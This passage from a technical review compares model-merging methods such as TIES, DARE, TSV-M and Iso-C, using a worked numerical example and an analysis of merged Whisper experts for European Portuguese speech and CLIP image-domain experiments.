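TIES is short for "trim, elect sign and merge". Yadav and colleagues designed it to prevent two kinds of interference in plain averaging: an important change in one expert is diluted by unimportant values in the others, and changes with opposite signs cancel. The method has three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
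2. **Elect a sign.** At each weight, add up the surviving entries. The sign of the total becomes the sign of the merged change.
3. **Average the entries that agree.** At each weight, take the mean of the surviving entries that have the elected sign. Zeros and entries with the other sign do not count.

The result, multiplied by λ, is the merged update.

Suppose trimming leaves one entry in each of the four task vectors. A keeps 0.8 on weight 1, B keeps −0.6 on weight 3, and C and D keep 0.5 and 0.4 on weight 2. No signs clash, so the second step changes nothing. At λ = 1 the merged update is (0.8, 0.45, −0.6), with a length of about 1.10.

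Sign election matters if each vector keeps two entries. Weight 3 then has −0.6 from B, 0.4 from C and −0.1 from D. These add up to −0.3, so the elected sign is negative. C's positive entry is dropped, and the merged change is the mean of the other two, −0.35.

TIES differs from a soup mainly at weight 1. Averaging shrinks A's change from 0.8 to 0.2 because it divides by all four experts. TIES at λ = 1 keeps the change at 0.8 because it divides only by the surviving experts that agree, and here there is only one. On weight 2, where the experts agree, the two methods give nearly the same value (0.4 and 0.45).

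This follows from the algorithm, whatever the experts learned. A large change made by one expert may add a useful skill or may damage what the base model could do elsewhere, and TIES restores it to full size in either case. The arithmetic alone cannot establish whether this explains any measured loss of robustness.

Yadav and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models. They grouped weights by how many experts had changed them substantially. Plain averaging produced smaller changes in weights that only one expert had changed substantially than in weights that several had. After trimming and averaging only the surviving entries, the changes were typically about the same size in both groups.

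They also write that λ = 1 in TIES is similar to λ = 1/T in task arithmetic, because TIES takes a mean. In the example, this is roughly true for weight 2 but wrong by a factor of four for weight 1. A smaller λ cannot turn TIES into a soup. Scaling the TIES update to the soup's length requires λ = 0.41 and gives (0.33, 0.18, −0.25), which still favours changes made by single experts.

The recipe for merging without validation data is to keep the top 20% of entries in each task vector and set λ = 1. It was developed by merging eleven experts tuned with (IA)³, which trains small vectors that rescale a model's internal signals and leaves its weights unchanged. The same recipe was then applied to fully fine-tuned models. Trimming is well supported, since keeping only the top 20% of each task vector left the average performance of those eleven experts about the same.

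The support for λ = 1 is weaker. In the original search, values from 0.9 to 1.1 did equally well. But when Yadav and colleagues removed one component of TIES at a time, again on (IA)³ models, replacing the tuned λ with 1 lowered performance by 5.2 points, more than removing any of the three steps did. For the T5-Large experts, the tuned λ usually lay between 1.5 and 2, which makes a change made by only one model larger than it was originally.

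Performance also depends heavily on getting the signs right. Flipping the signs of the largest 20% or 30% of entries in a task vector steadily destroyed the expert's performance, while flipping the rest had little effect. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a jointly trained model instead of electing them, the merged model's average score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the 73.1 of joint fine-tuning. So election often gives the wrong sign, at least by the standard of joint training.

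Implementations of TIES can differ in how they apply trimming. Yadav and colleagues define it over the whole task vector, so a layer that changed little in fine-tuning may lose nearly all of its changes. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P, 2026) trims each block of weights separately, so every layer keeps the largest 20% of its changes.

### DARE

DARE ("drop and rescale") sparsifies task vectors before another method combines them. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) set each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divide the remaining entries by 1 − p. At p = 0.9, about 90% of the entries become zero and the rest grow tenfold. Two experts then both keep their entries for a given weight only 1% of the time, so their updates rarely overlap.

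With p = 0.5, the surviving entries in the example double. One possible draw turns the four vectors into (1.6, 0, 0.2), (0, 0.8, 0), (0, 1.0, 0.8) and (0, 0.8, 0). Their average is (0.4, 0.65, 0.25), compared with (0.2, 0.4, −0.05) before dropping. The third entry changes sign because B's −0.6 was dropped. Averaged over many draws, the result would approach (0.2, 0.4, −0.05), but a developer uses only one draw.

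DARE works in large networks because each output of a layer is a sum over thousands of weights. It keeps each entry of the update with probability 1 − p and divides the kept entries by 1 − p, so the expected output stays the same and most of the random errors cancel in the sum. When Yu and colleagues dropped 90% of the entries in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the internal representations kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the originals. Without rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.68. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) extends the argument from a layer's output to the model's loss.

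An unchanged expected output is not enough if the random error is large. For a single layer, the variance that dropping adds to an output is

p / (1 − p) × sum of (weight change × input)²

The first factor rises from 1 at a drop rate of p = 0.5 to 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99, so high drop rates are safe only when the weight changes are small.

Yu and colleagues' experiments fit this. They found that DARE works when most changes are within about 0.002. They also measured a coding model's changes against Llama 2, although its developers had tuned it from Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 trained on much more code. Many of these changes exceeded 0.01, and dropping only 10% of the changes cut the model's score on a programming test from 63.4 to zero. Larger models also tolerated more dropping. A 70-billion-parameter mathematics model still performed well at p = 0.99, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter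 versions did not.

DARE also makes the task vector longer, although the model's behaviour hardly changes. The expected squared length grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p), so at p = 0.9 the vector becomes about 3.2 times as long. Nearly all of the extra length is random noise, so a merged model's distance from the base model can overstate how much the merge altered it.

DARE has no single recommended drop rate. Yu and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.9, and 0.99, on individual models. They then merged large language models with task arithmetic or TIES, choosing a λ of 0.5 or 1.0 and letting TIES keep 50%, 70% or 90% of the entries. If TIES follows DARE, its trimming step removes the zeros first. If TIES keeps a larger share of the entries than DARE did, trimming removes only zeros.

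On single models, Yu and colleagues found that dropping entries at random usually preserved performance better than TIES's rule of keeping the largest, especially at high drop rates. They argue that the many small entries together contribute a good deal, and that random dropping keeps a fair sample of them. If only the largest entries are kept, rescaling does not make up for the missing small ones, because it enlarges entries that were already the largest.

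### PCB and SCE

PCB and SCE also adjust the entries of task vectors before combining them. *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (Chaves, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes PCB, or parameter competition balancing, as rescaling individual parameters according to how they compete. Unlike TIES, which either keeps or removes an entry, PCB can therefore also scale it up or down. SCE is named after its three steps: select, calculate and erase.

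### From lists of weights to matrices

Most of a network's weights belong to matrices, each of which turns a layer's input signals into output signals. A method that treats all the weights as one long list ignores which input and output each weight connects.

Suppose one expert changes only the weight from input 1 to output 1, and another changes only the weight from input 2 to output 1. The experts change different weights, so TIES finds no conflict. But when both inputs are active, both changes affect output 1. *ISO* (2026) argues more generally that methods based on matrix structure can reduce interference that rules working on one weight at a time miss.

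These methods rely on singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here Δ is an expert's change to one weight matrix, which is that matrix's part of the expert's task vector. Each component measures how far the input points in the direction v, multiplies that by the singular value σ, and adds the result to the output in the direction u. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The components are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest. In the rest of this section, a "direction" of a matrix means one such component.

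### TSV-M

Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2024), in *Task Singular Vectors*, introduced TSV-M, short for task singular vectors merging. For each weight matrix it works as follows:

1. Compute the SVD of each expert's change.
2. Keep the strongest 1/T of each expert's directions.
3. Put all the retained output directions side by side in a matrix U and the input directions in a matrix V. Put their singular values on the diagonal of a matrix Σ.
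4. Orthogonalise U and V: replace each with the nearest matrix whose columns are at right angles.
5. Multiply the three matrices together again to get the merged change, UΣVᵀ.

The fourth step is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which another SVD solves exactly. If U = PDQᵀ, the orthogonalised version is PQᵀ, which keeps U's singular vectors and sets all its singular values to 1.

Keeping only 1/T of each expert's directions, where T is the number of experts, leaves room to orthogonalise them. Suppose there are ten experts and a matrix has 1,000 directions. Each expert contributes 100, for a total of 1,000, which just fits. If every expert contributed all of its directions, there would be 10,000 columns, but only 1,000 can be at right angles to each other. Crisostomi explains that orthogonalising therefore distorts the experts' directions less after truncation than before it. Truncation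 alone would not remove the conflicts between experts.

To apply TSV-M to the example, we place the three weights on the diagonal of a 3 × 3 matrix with zeros elsewhere. The singular values of this matrix are the absolute values of its diagonal entries. A quarter of three directions is less than one, so we let each expert keep one. A contributes a direction of strength 0.8 on weight 1. B contributes one of strength 0.6 on weight 3, and its direction carries the minus sign. C and D contribute strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 in the same direction, on weight 2.

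Adding these components would give weight 2 an update of 0.9. But four directions cannot all be at right angles in three dimensions, so orthogonalising shrinks the two that coincide. It divides each by √2 on the input side and again on the output side, which halves their joint contribution to 0.45. The merged update is (0.8, 0.45, −0.6), the same as with TIES.

The exact match arises because every direction in this small example involves a single weight. In a real layer, a direction mixes many weights, and two experts' directions usually overlap only in part. If the layer has enough dimensions, TSV-M sets them at right angles, and each keeps its full singular value. As in the example, if a direction belongs to one expert and is at right angles to all the others, TSV-M at λ = 1 adds it at full strength, while a soup divides it by T.

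By default, TSV-M keeps 1/T of the directions and uses λ = 1. Crisostomi reports that λ needs no tuning. The SVD applies only to matrices, so weights stored as vectors, such as biases, need another rule. *ISO* describes task arithmetic as the usual fallback.

Orthogonalising can also fail numerically. When Carvalho and colleagues merged their speech recognisers, the Procrustes solution became unstable if TSV-M kept more than half of each expert's directions. They replaced it with five rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, which approximates the same kind of matrix by repeated multiplication. Their variant, BoostedTSV-M, raises small singular values before merging. The SCORE method of Chaves and colleagues reuses TSV-M's orthogonal directions but removes the parts in which experts conflict.

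### Iso-C and Iso-CTS

Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025), in *No Task Left Behind*, start from the sum used in task arithmetic. They found that its strength is concentrated in a few directions, mostly ones that related tasks share. An expert whose task resembles no other therefore gets little influence. Their method Iso-C, short for isotropic merging in common subspace, makes all directions equally strong:

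1. Add the experts' changes to a weight matrix and compute the SVD of the sum.
2. Calculate the mean of its singular values.
3. Replace every singular value with that mean and rebuild the matrix.

In the example, the sum is (0.8, 1.6, −0.2), so the singular values are 1.6, 0.8 and 0.2, and their mean is 0.87. The merged update at λ = 1 is (0.87, 0.87, −0.87), which has length 1.50.

Weight 3 now changes as much as weight 2, although all four experts changed weight 2 in the same direction and their changes to weight 3 largely cancelled out. Levelling the singular values boosts a weak direction whether it is weak because only one expert used it or because the experts' changes conflicted.

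Levelling shortens the update unless its singular values are already equal, because it preserves their sum, and for a given sum the length is smallest when they are equal. In the example, the length falls from 1.80 to 1.50. The reduction is larger when the original values are more uneven.

Marczak and colleagues also tested levelling on single experts, where it lowered average performance by 3.3%. Its benefit in merging must therefore come from correcting the imbalance that the sum creates.

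Iso-C can use only the directions that stand out in the sum. With many different tasks, some of what one expert learned may hardly appear there. Iso-CTS, where the added letters stand for "task-specific", replaces the weakest common directions with directions from individual experts:

1. Keep the strongest k of the r directions in the sum.
2. From each expert's change, remove the part whose output lies along those common directions.
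3. Compute the SVD of what remains and keep its strongest (r − k)/T directions.
4. Put the common and individual directions together and orthogonalise them as in TSV-M.
5. Set every singular value to the mean of the retained ones and rebuild the matrix.

By default, Iso-CTS takes 80% of its directions from the sum; these are the common directions. For a matrix with 1,000 directions and ten experts, it takes 800 from the sum and 20 from each expert. TSV-M would take 100 from each expert and none from the sum. If the common share is 100%, Iso-CTS becomes Iso-C. Marczak and colleagues found that any share between 50% and 90% gave nearly the same accuracy when they merged 20 image classifiers. The weakest common directions had contributed almost nothing, so replacing them had little effect.

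Marczak and colleagues chose λ for Iso-C and Iso-CTS using validation data from the merged tasks, and the best values fell as the number of experts grew. For a mid-sized CLIP model, going from eight experts to twenty lowered the best λ from 1.4 to 0.8 for Iso-C and from 1.6 to 1.1 for Iso-CTS. Both methods average biases and other weights outside matrices, as in a model soup, even when λ for the matrices is above 1.

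### What λ = 1 means in each method

The number λ does not measure the same thing across methods, because it multiplies a different quantity in each. For the four example experts:

| Method and setting | Merged update | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, or task arithmetic at λ = 1/4 | (0.2, 0.4, −0.05) | 0.45 |
| Task arithmetic at λ = 0.4 | (0.32, 0.64, −0.08) | 0.72 |
| Task arithmetic at λ = 1 | (0.8, 1.6, −0.2) | 1.80 |
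| TIES, one entry per expert, λ = 1 | (0.8, 0.45, −0.6) | 1.10 |
| TSV-M, one direction per expert, λ = 1 | (0.8, 0.45, −0.6) | 1.10 |
| Iso-C at λ = 1 | (0.87, 0.87, −0.87) | 1.50 |

The longest single task vector, A's, has length 0.86. Every method at λ = 1 therefore puts the merged model further from the base than any one expert is, while the soup is about half as far from the base as A is. The updates also differ in direction, with an angle of about 41 degrees between the soup and TIES updates whatever the value of λ.

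Comparisons between methods are harder to interpret because a difference in accuracy may come from the direction of the update, its length, or both. Chaves and colleagues fix λ = 1 throughout, since tuning it on the unseen domain would defeat the purpose of their test. This is reasonable without suitable validation data, but a shared λ does not give the methods updates of equal size. The Portuguese study uses recommended settings, which are closer to how people use the methods, but it does not separate the effects of direction and length either.

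## Where did each method land when ten Portuguese speech domains were merged?

Carvalho and colleagues provide the most direct test of how merging methods trade specialisation for robustness, because they applied every method to the same ten experts and tested each merged model on six kinds of speech. Each expert is a copy of Whisper Large-v3 fine-tuned on one of the European Portuguese collections.

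### The experts and the test data

The training collections range from 7.3 hours of adult speech to 66.1 hours of speech from the city of Braga. The in-domain score is the unweighted mean error over ten test sets, so a set of about 24 minutes with two speakers counts as much as a telephone set of 9.7 hours with 604 speakers.

Five more test sets cover European Portuguese domains that no expert trained on: Common Voice (sentences recorded by volunteers), speech from children aged 3 to 6, speech from children aged 7 to 10, Português Fundamental (a survey of everyday speech) and VoxCeleb-PT (recordings of well-known people). All fifteen sets come from *CAMÕES*, a benchmark that Carvalho, Teixeira and colleagues (2025) built because most resources for Portuguese speech recognition focus on Brazilian Portuguese.

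The tests outside European Portuguese vary in size, from about 46 hours of speech for Brazilian Portuguese to only 3.5 hours for African and Asian Portuguese combined. The English test sets come from a public leaderboard.

Carvalho and colleagues wrote MergeWhisper to run the merges. It extends Arcee AI's *mergekit*, a toolkit for merging language models that does not support Whisper. Arcee AI's published list of *mergekit* methods includes soups, Model Stock, task arithmetic, TIES and SCE. MergeWhisper adds PCB, TSV-M and the two Iso methods. It also offers the Karcher mean and Multi-SLERP, two less common methods that average along a curved surface instead of a straight line. In total, it offers eleven published algorithms, plus the BoostedTSV-M variant.

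### The results

The table gives error rates in per cent for nine of the models. The soup here is the average of the ten experts, without the base model.

| Model | In-domain | New European Portuguese domains | African and Asian Portuguese | Brazilian Portuguese | English | FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.62 | 25.21 | 29.00 | 22.17 | 7.17 | 7.43 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 8.54 | 17.65 | 23.96 | 27.00 | 8.83 | 9.63 |
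| Soup | 10.15 | 17.60 | 23.04 | 21.43 | 7.14 | 7.40 |
| Model Stock | 15.02 | 24.49 | 28.45 | 22.27 | 7.20 | 6.79 |
| Task arithmetic | 10.23 | 17.63 | 22.90 | 21.01 | 7.12 | 7.48 |
| TIES | 10.45 | 17.76 | 23.78 | 27.62 | 8.77 | 14.03 |
| PCB | 9.79 | 16.94 | 22.19 | 23.02 | 7.17 | 8.92 |
| TSV-M | 9.41 | 16.07 | 21.61 | 22.12 | 7.24 | 9.68 |
| BoostedTSV-M | 9.27 | 16.11 | 21.58 | 24.98 | 7.60 | 10.37 |

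Two versions of the paper give different FLEURS averages, although they agree on Portuguese and English for the base model and joint fine-tuning. The table above uses the lower set. Here are both sets for seven models:

| Model | FLEURS, lower set | FLEURS, higher set |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.43 | 12.06 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 9.63 | 16.25 |
| Soup | 7.40 | 11.84 |
| Soup including the base model | 6.98 | 11.68 |
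| Model Stock | 6.79 | 11.46 |
| Task arithmetic | 7.48 | 11.78 |
| TIES | 14.03 | 19.77 |

The gap between the two sets varies by method, from 4.3 points for task arithmetic to 6.6 for joint fine-tuning. A change in scoring might explain it. The average mixes word error rates with character error rates, which Carvalho and colleagues use for languages written without clear word boundaries. It also depends on how they treat punctuation and spelling before counting errors. A conclusion about FLEURS is safer if it holds in both sets.

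### The frontier of in-domain error against FLEURS error

With the higher set, the methods on the frontier, from lowest to highest in-domain value, are joint fine-tuning (8.54 in-domain, 16.25 on FLEURS), BoostedTSV-M, TSV-M, PCB, the soup (10.15, 11.84), task arithmetic (10.23, 11.78), the soup that includes the base model (11.25, 11.68) and Model Stock (15.02, 11.46).

With the lower set, joint fine-tuning beats TSV-M and BoostedTSV-M on both measures. It has less in-domain error than either, and its FLEURS error of 9.63 is just below TSV-M's 9.68. The soup beats task arithmetic by 0.08 points on each measure. That leaves joint fine-tuning, PCB, the two soups and Model Stock as the methods that no other method beats on both measures.

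So it is unclear whether TSV-M retains other languages better than joint fine-tuning. One set of figures shows a clear advantage for TSV-M, while the other shows a tie, with joint fine-tuning ahead by only 0.05 points. In the second set, TSV-M has 0.87 points more in-domain error and no gain on FLEURS to offset it.

The lower end of the frontier is much more stable. The soup achieves 77% of joint fine-tuning's in-domain improvement over the base model, while Model Stock achieves only 8%. The soup's FLEURS error is no higher than the base model's in either set. Going from Model Stock to the soup cuts in-domain error by 4.87 points and raises FLEURS error by 0.61 points in the lower set or 0.38 in the higher. That is a good trade unless other languages matter far more than European Portuguese.

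Model Stock scores close to the base model, as we would expect from a method that treats what each expert learned about its own domain as noise.

TIES is off the frontier in both sets. It does worse than the soup on all six tests, by 0.30 points in-domain and by 6.6 or 7.9 points on FLEURS. Its results on Brazilian Portuguese and English are also worse, and are close to those of joint fine-tuning.

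TIES brings a change made by one expert into the merge at full size, but that can't be enough on its own to cause this kind of damage. TSV-M does something similar with whole directions, and its error stays within 0.1 points of the base model's on both Brazilian Portuguese and English.

The Iso methods also did worse than the soup on all six tests, though by smaller margins. Iso-C had an in-domain error of 11.44 and Iso-CTS had 12.59. Their FLEURS errors in the lower set were 8.21 and 7.61, respectively. Both methods did well in their inventors' image experiments, which used validation data to choose λ.

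### Unseen domains in the same language

On new European Portuguese domains there is hardly any trade-off, since the merging methods that specialise most also transfer best. TSV-M has lower error than PCB both in-domain and on the new domains, and PCB's error is lower than the soup's by less than two thirds of a point on both. TSV-M's error on the new domains is 16.07, against 17.65 for joint fine-tuning and 25.21 for the base model. The pattern is the same for African and Asian Portuguese.

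The results for each test set show where TSV-M's advantage comes from:

| New domain | Hours of test speech | Base model | Joint fine-tuning | TSV-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 1.8 | 9.98 | 10.35 | 9.85 |
| Children aged 3–6 | 0.3 | 42.25 | 25.26 | 20.64 |
| Children aged 7–10 | 1.7 | 12.15 | 4.40 | 3.98 |
| Português Fundamental | 4.2 | 49.12 | 39.27 | 37.61 |
| VoxCeleb-PT | 2.9 | 12.56 | 8.95 | 8.29 |

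TSV-M beats joint fine-tuning on all five, which is decent evidence that the advantage is real. The size of the advantage is less certain, because more than half of the 1.58-point difference in the averages comes from the youngest children's set, which has about 18 minutes of speech from 16 speakers. Without that set, the difference is 0.81 points.

Some of these domains may also be closer to the training data than they appear. Annika Hämäläinen led the papers describing both sets of children's speech and the adult and elderly collections used in training. Similar recording methods or transcription rules could help models transfer from the training collections to the children's speech. The gains on Português Fundamental and VoxCeleb-PT do not depend on this connection.

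The paper's headline result, that BoostedTSV-M outperforms joint fine-tuning on European Portuguese, is more fragile. BoostedTSV-M averages 11.55 across all fifteen test sets, ten in-domain and five new, against 11.58 for joint fine-tuning. Carvalho and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant (p < 0.001), but joint fine-tuning leads by 10.60 to 10.90 if we leave out the youngest children. It also leads, by about 11.2 to 11.5, if we weight the sets by hours of speech. Joint fine-tuning is still the better choice for someone who cares only about the ten training domains, and BoostedTSV-M for someone who expects new ones.

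Results also varied across the in-domain collections. About half of the improvement from joint fine-tuning comes from two of them, the adult and elderly speakers, where error fell from 18.94 to 2.33 and from 26.70 to 7.67. On two other collections, both joint fine-tuning and TSV-M did worse than the base model. One of these is MuAViC, an audio-visual collection, where error was 12.72 for the base model, 13.91 for joint fine-tuning and 14.97 for TSV-M. Training an expert on MuAViC alone reduced error to 11.55, but both ways of combining the domains lost that gain. This looks like interference, although the MuAViC test set is the one with only two speakers.

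Merging can also improve results on a training domain. On PostPort, TSV-M scored 14.11, better than both PostPort's own expert (15.48) and joint fine-tuning (14.91). Changes learned from the other nine collections evidently helped.

### Brazilian Portuguese, English and the other languages

Specialisation can raise error outside European Portuguese, by an amount that depends on the method and the test. On Brazilian Portuguese, joint fine-tuning raised the base model's error by 4.8 points, TIES by 5.5 and BoostedTSV-M by 2.8. TSV-M left it unchanged, while the soup and the Karcher mean lowered it by 0.7 and 1.2 points.

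Brazilian Portuguese is an odd case because it is close enough to the training data for a gentle merge to help, but different enough for a strong one to hurt. The soup used the same European training data as joint fine-tuning, so the poor result from joint fine-tuning doesn't show that those data are bad for Brazilian speech.

On English, most merges stayed within 0.1 points of the base model. The exceptions were BoostedTSV-M, TIES and the two Iso methods, and only TIES lost as much as joint fine-tuning did. Losses were larger on FLEURS. In the lower set, PCB and TSV-M raised the average error by 1.5 and 2.3 points over the base model, although they barely affected English. English is probably Whisper's strongest language, so a merge that does well on an English test may still have damaged weaker languages.

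### Did the merges improve languages that nobody trained on?

Some merged models made fewer errors than the base model on the FLEURS languages, even though none of the fine-tuning data was in those languages. Carvalho and colleagues guess that the experts learned about acoustic conditions common to recordings in different languages, such as noise, speaking style or transmission channel. If so, merging experts trained on ten varied collections would help the model handle a range of recordings in any language.

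The results don't support this idea very well, though it is reasonable. In both sets of figures, Model Stock improves the most, by 0.64 or 0.60 points, and the soup improves less, by 0.03 or 0.22. Yet judging by its in-domain error, Model Stock absorbed the least from the experts. If knowledge of acoustic conditions were responsible, models that absorbed more of it should have improved more, unless damage to the other languages cancelled the benefit. English should also have improved, but no merge improved it by more than 0.05 points.

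The improvement could also have other causes, such as a drop in invented text. Whisper sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke. Carvalho and colleagues reduced this problem for all models by first cutting the recordings into stretches of speech, but if some invented text remained, a small change to the weights could remove it in one or two languages and shift the average. Scores for each language would show whether the improvement is widespread. A better test of the acoustic explanation would be to merge experts trained only on clean studio speech. If that explanation is right, the merge should bring no such gain.

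### Is the task arithmetic result really a soup?

Task arithmetic and the soup scored almost the same on every test, which is suspicious. The two methods differ only in λ, and with ten experts the commonly recommended λ of 0.4 makes task arithmetic's update four times as long as the soup's. Such different updates are unlikely to give the same errors throughout.

The likely reason is how the software scales the experts. For plain averaging, mergekit's documentation describes a "normalize" option, on by default, that makes the models' weights add up to one, and it lists the same parameters for task arithmetic. If MergeWhisper kept the option on, task arithmetic would average the task vectors instead of adding them up, and the result would be a soup. Giving each expert a weight of one tenth would have the same effect. The paper says it uses the original publications' default settings but does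 not give the value of λ, and the paper that introduced task arithmetic sets λ using validation data.

The Karcher mean's scores match those of task arithmetic to within 0.05 points on all six tests. We would expect this if both were plain averages of the ten experts, because a curved average of models that lie very close together is practically the same as a straight one. According to Arcee AI, naming a base model has no effect on the Karcher mean, which is also consistent with this explanation.

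An exact average of the task vectors should reproduce the soup, yet task arithmetic did 0.42 points better on Brazilian Portuguese. Rounding of the stored weights might contribute to the gap, but 0.42 points over some 46 hours of speech seems a lot for rounding.

The task arithmetic row is therefore evidence about averaging, not about whether adding up task vectors with a larger λ is equally safe for other languages. The soup, task arithmetic, the Karcher mean and Multi-SLERP are probably four ways of computing nearly the same model, so their results are not four independent confirmations that simple methods preserve robustness.

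Adding the base model to the soup as an eleventh equal share shrinks the merged update by only an eleventh, yet in-domain error rises by 1.1 points, from 10.15 to 11.25. If error changed in a straight line between the soup and the base model, it would rise only to 10.65. On the new European Portuguese domains, error rises less than a straight line predicts, to 17.97 instead of 18.29. The in-domain result might be explained if the base model received more than an equal share, but that should have hurt the new domains too.

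In-domain error may also still be falling steeply at the soup. If so, a somewhat longer update in the same direction would specialise the model more. Carvalho and colleagues could check both explanations by publishing the merge configurations and testing the soup's direction at several values of λ.

### The experts had much gentler training than the joint model

The comparison with joint fine-tuning has a more serious problem, because the joint model was trained much more than the experts were. It trained for 10 epochs (passes through its data) with a peak learning rate of 0.00001, while each expert trained for 3 epochs at 0.000002, a fifth of that rate. Both used batches of 256 recordings, and an expert had on average only a tenth of the data, so the joint model took about 33 times as many steps as the average expert, and its steps were larger.

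More and larger training steps usually take a model further from its base, and may make it forget more. Some of the robustness that the merges retained may therefore come from the experts' short training rather than from merging. Carvalho and colleagues chose the low learning rate because higher ones made the experts' training unstable and sometimes stopped it from converging, but the comparison still doesn't separate the effect of merging from the effect of training.

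The experts, each tested on its own domain, had an average error of 8.39, slightly below the joint model's 8.54, without the joint model's extra training. This suggests that joint training at a lower rate, or for fewer epochs, might have reached similar in-domain accuracy with less forgetting, although ten specialised models are not directly comparable to one general model. Joint fine-tuning would then score better on Brazilian Portuguese, English and FLEURS, and the merges would compare less favourably with it.

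Another check, which needs no training, would be to average the existing joint model with the base model, as WiSE-FT does. If some mixture of the two had lower error than PCB or TSV-M both in-domain and on FLEURS, the remaining reasons to merge separate experts would be practical, such as being able to add a new domain without retraining on all the old ones.

The study also reports each expert's error only on its own domain, not on English or FLEURS, so we can't tell how much ability the experts had lost before merging. If they had lost very little, most of the damage in the TIES model must have come from the merge. If several had lost a lot, TIES may have preserved that loss while averaging diluted it. Testing the ten existing experts on FLEURS would distinguish these cases.

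### Other limits of the comparison

Using default settings is a fair test of what a user gets without validation data. But a lower λ for TIES might have preserved much more of Whisper's ability in other languages, so the results are stronger evidence against the default TIES recipe than against trimming and sign election themselves. BoostedTSV-M had an advantage over the untuned methods because Carvalho and colleagues chose its boosting threshold after trying a range of values.

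The paper also uses only one base model and one set of experts, and reports no repeated runs with different random seeds. Chance could easily explain differences of a tenth of a point between the averaging methods, but it is unlikely to explain differences of several points, such as those between TIES and the soup on Brazilian Portuguese or FLEURS.

All ten experts learned the same language, which probably favours the soup, because it keeps shared changes better than individual ones. The soup achieves 77% of the joint model's improvement, and much of that must come from changes the experts share, such as adjustments to European Portuguese pronunciation and to the way its transcripts are written. Experts in ten different languages or ten unrelated tasks would share less, so the soup would probably specialise less, and methods that preserve individual experts' changes would help more.

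## Do other experiments rank the methods the same way?

Other experiments rank the methods differently. On the ten Portuguese experts, TIES did worse than a plain soup on all six tests, but it did better than the soup in most other studies that include both. In a large comparison of language models, it also retained more of the base models' general ability than any other method. Task arithmetic's results vary even more. It matched the soup on Portuguese speech, but in one image experiment it scored 5% on a test where the base model scored 56%. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of λ and from how well the base model already did on the OOD test.

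### Leaving out one image domain at a time

Chaves and colleagues tested merged models on image domains that none of their experts had been fine-tuned on. They used eight datasets, each divided into domains such as drawing styles, camera locations or types of medical scanner, and fine-tuned one copy of CLIP per domain. For each of the 49 domains, they merged the experts for the other domains in the same dataset and tested the result on the one left out. DomainNet has six domains, including paintings, sketches and photographs, so each merge combines five experts. Four of the datasets have only four domains, so each merge combines three.

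Every method ran at λ = 1. The table gives accuracy for the small CLIP model. The table's last two columns separate the five datasets on which the base model scores above 50% from the three on which it scores below 25%. Those three contain images of wildlife, skin lesions and retinas.

| Model | All eight (%) | DomainNet (%) | Five with a strong base (%) | Three with a weak base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
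| Base model | 55.6 | 56.1 | 75.0 | 23.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.5 | 5.4 | 45.4 | 37.6 |
| TIES | 64.8 | 53.2 | 76.7 | 45.1 |
| PCB | 63.4 | 58.5 | 78.5 | 38.2 |
| TSV-M | 65.0 | 55.6 | 77.8 | 43.4 |
| Iso-C | 61.3 | 55.8 | 77.6 | 34.1 |
| SCORE | 65.7 | 58.7 | 78.5 | 44.3 |

Task arithmetic collapses because, with five experts, λ = 1 makes its update five times as long as the soup's. With three experts, accuracy fell less, from 79.8% to 66.7% on OfficeHome and from 94.9% to 93.4% on PACS, a small set of photographs and drawings. These results are evidence against λ = 1, but they don't show that task arithmetic fails when λ suits the number of experts.

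The study doesn't include a soup, which would have been the obvious comparison. The closest substitute is an ensemble of the experts, which scored 64.6% across the eight datasets. TIES and TSV-M beat it by less than half a percentage point.

TIES has the highest score of all the merges on the three datasets where the base model is weak. On the other five it comes sixth of eight, counting two methods that the table omits. DomainNet and the skin-lesion set both have six domains, and so five experts per merge, but TIES was 5.3 points behind PCB on DomainNet and 12.0 points ahead on skin lesions. The two datasets differ in other ways, including training length (10 epochs for DomainNet and 20 for skin lesions), but a plausible explanation is that TIES brings in more of what the experts learned, which helps when the base model performs poorly on the images and hurts when it already does well.

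SCORE's lead is less secure than the averages suggest. It beats TSV-M by 0.74 points on average on the small model, and nearly all of that comes from the skin-lesion set, where it is 5.9 points ahead. Chaves and colleagues, who invented SCORE, also adjusted its pruning threshold for the medical datasets, so it got some tuning that the other methods did not.

### Tasks that no expert learned

Several studies hold out whole tasks instead of domains. In *RegMean++* (2025), the researchers picked two of eight image classification tasks at random, merged the experts for the other six, and averaged five such runs. These are the results for the small CLIP model:

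| Method | Six merged tasks (%) | Two held-out tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 70.2 | 50.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.7 | 42.6 |
| TIES | 73.0 | 51.7 |

TIES beat the soup on both measures, and did so again with two larger CLIP models, but its lead on held-out tasks never exceeded 1.1 points. Task arithmetic was slightly better than TIES on the merged tasks but nine points worse on the held-out ones. *Training-free Task Classification for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2026) reports a similar gap with eight merged tasks. Task arithmetic scored 44.3% on six unseen tasks, and TIES scored 55.2%.

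*RegMean++* also tested the merged models on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. TIES scored lowest of the three, at 55.4%, compared with 57.2% for the soup and 58.8% for task arithmetic. But it was already 2.7 points behind the soup on clean images, and it lost slightly less accuracy than the soup when the images were corrupted. Its lower score on corrupted images therefore reflects weaker performance on the tasks themselves rather than greater sensitivity to corruption.

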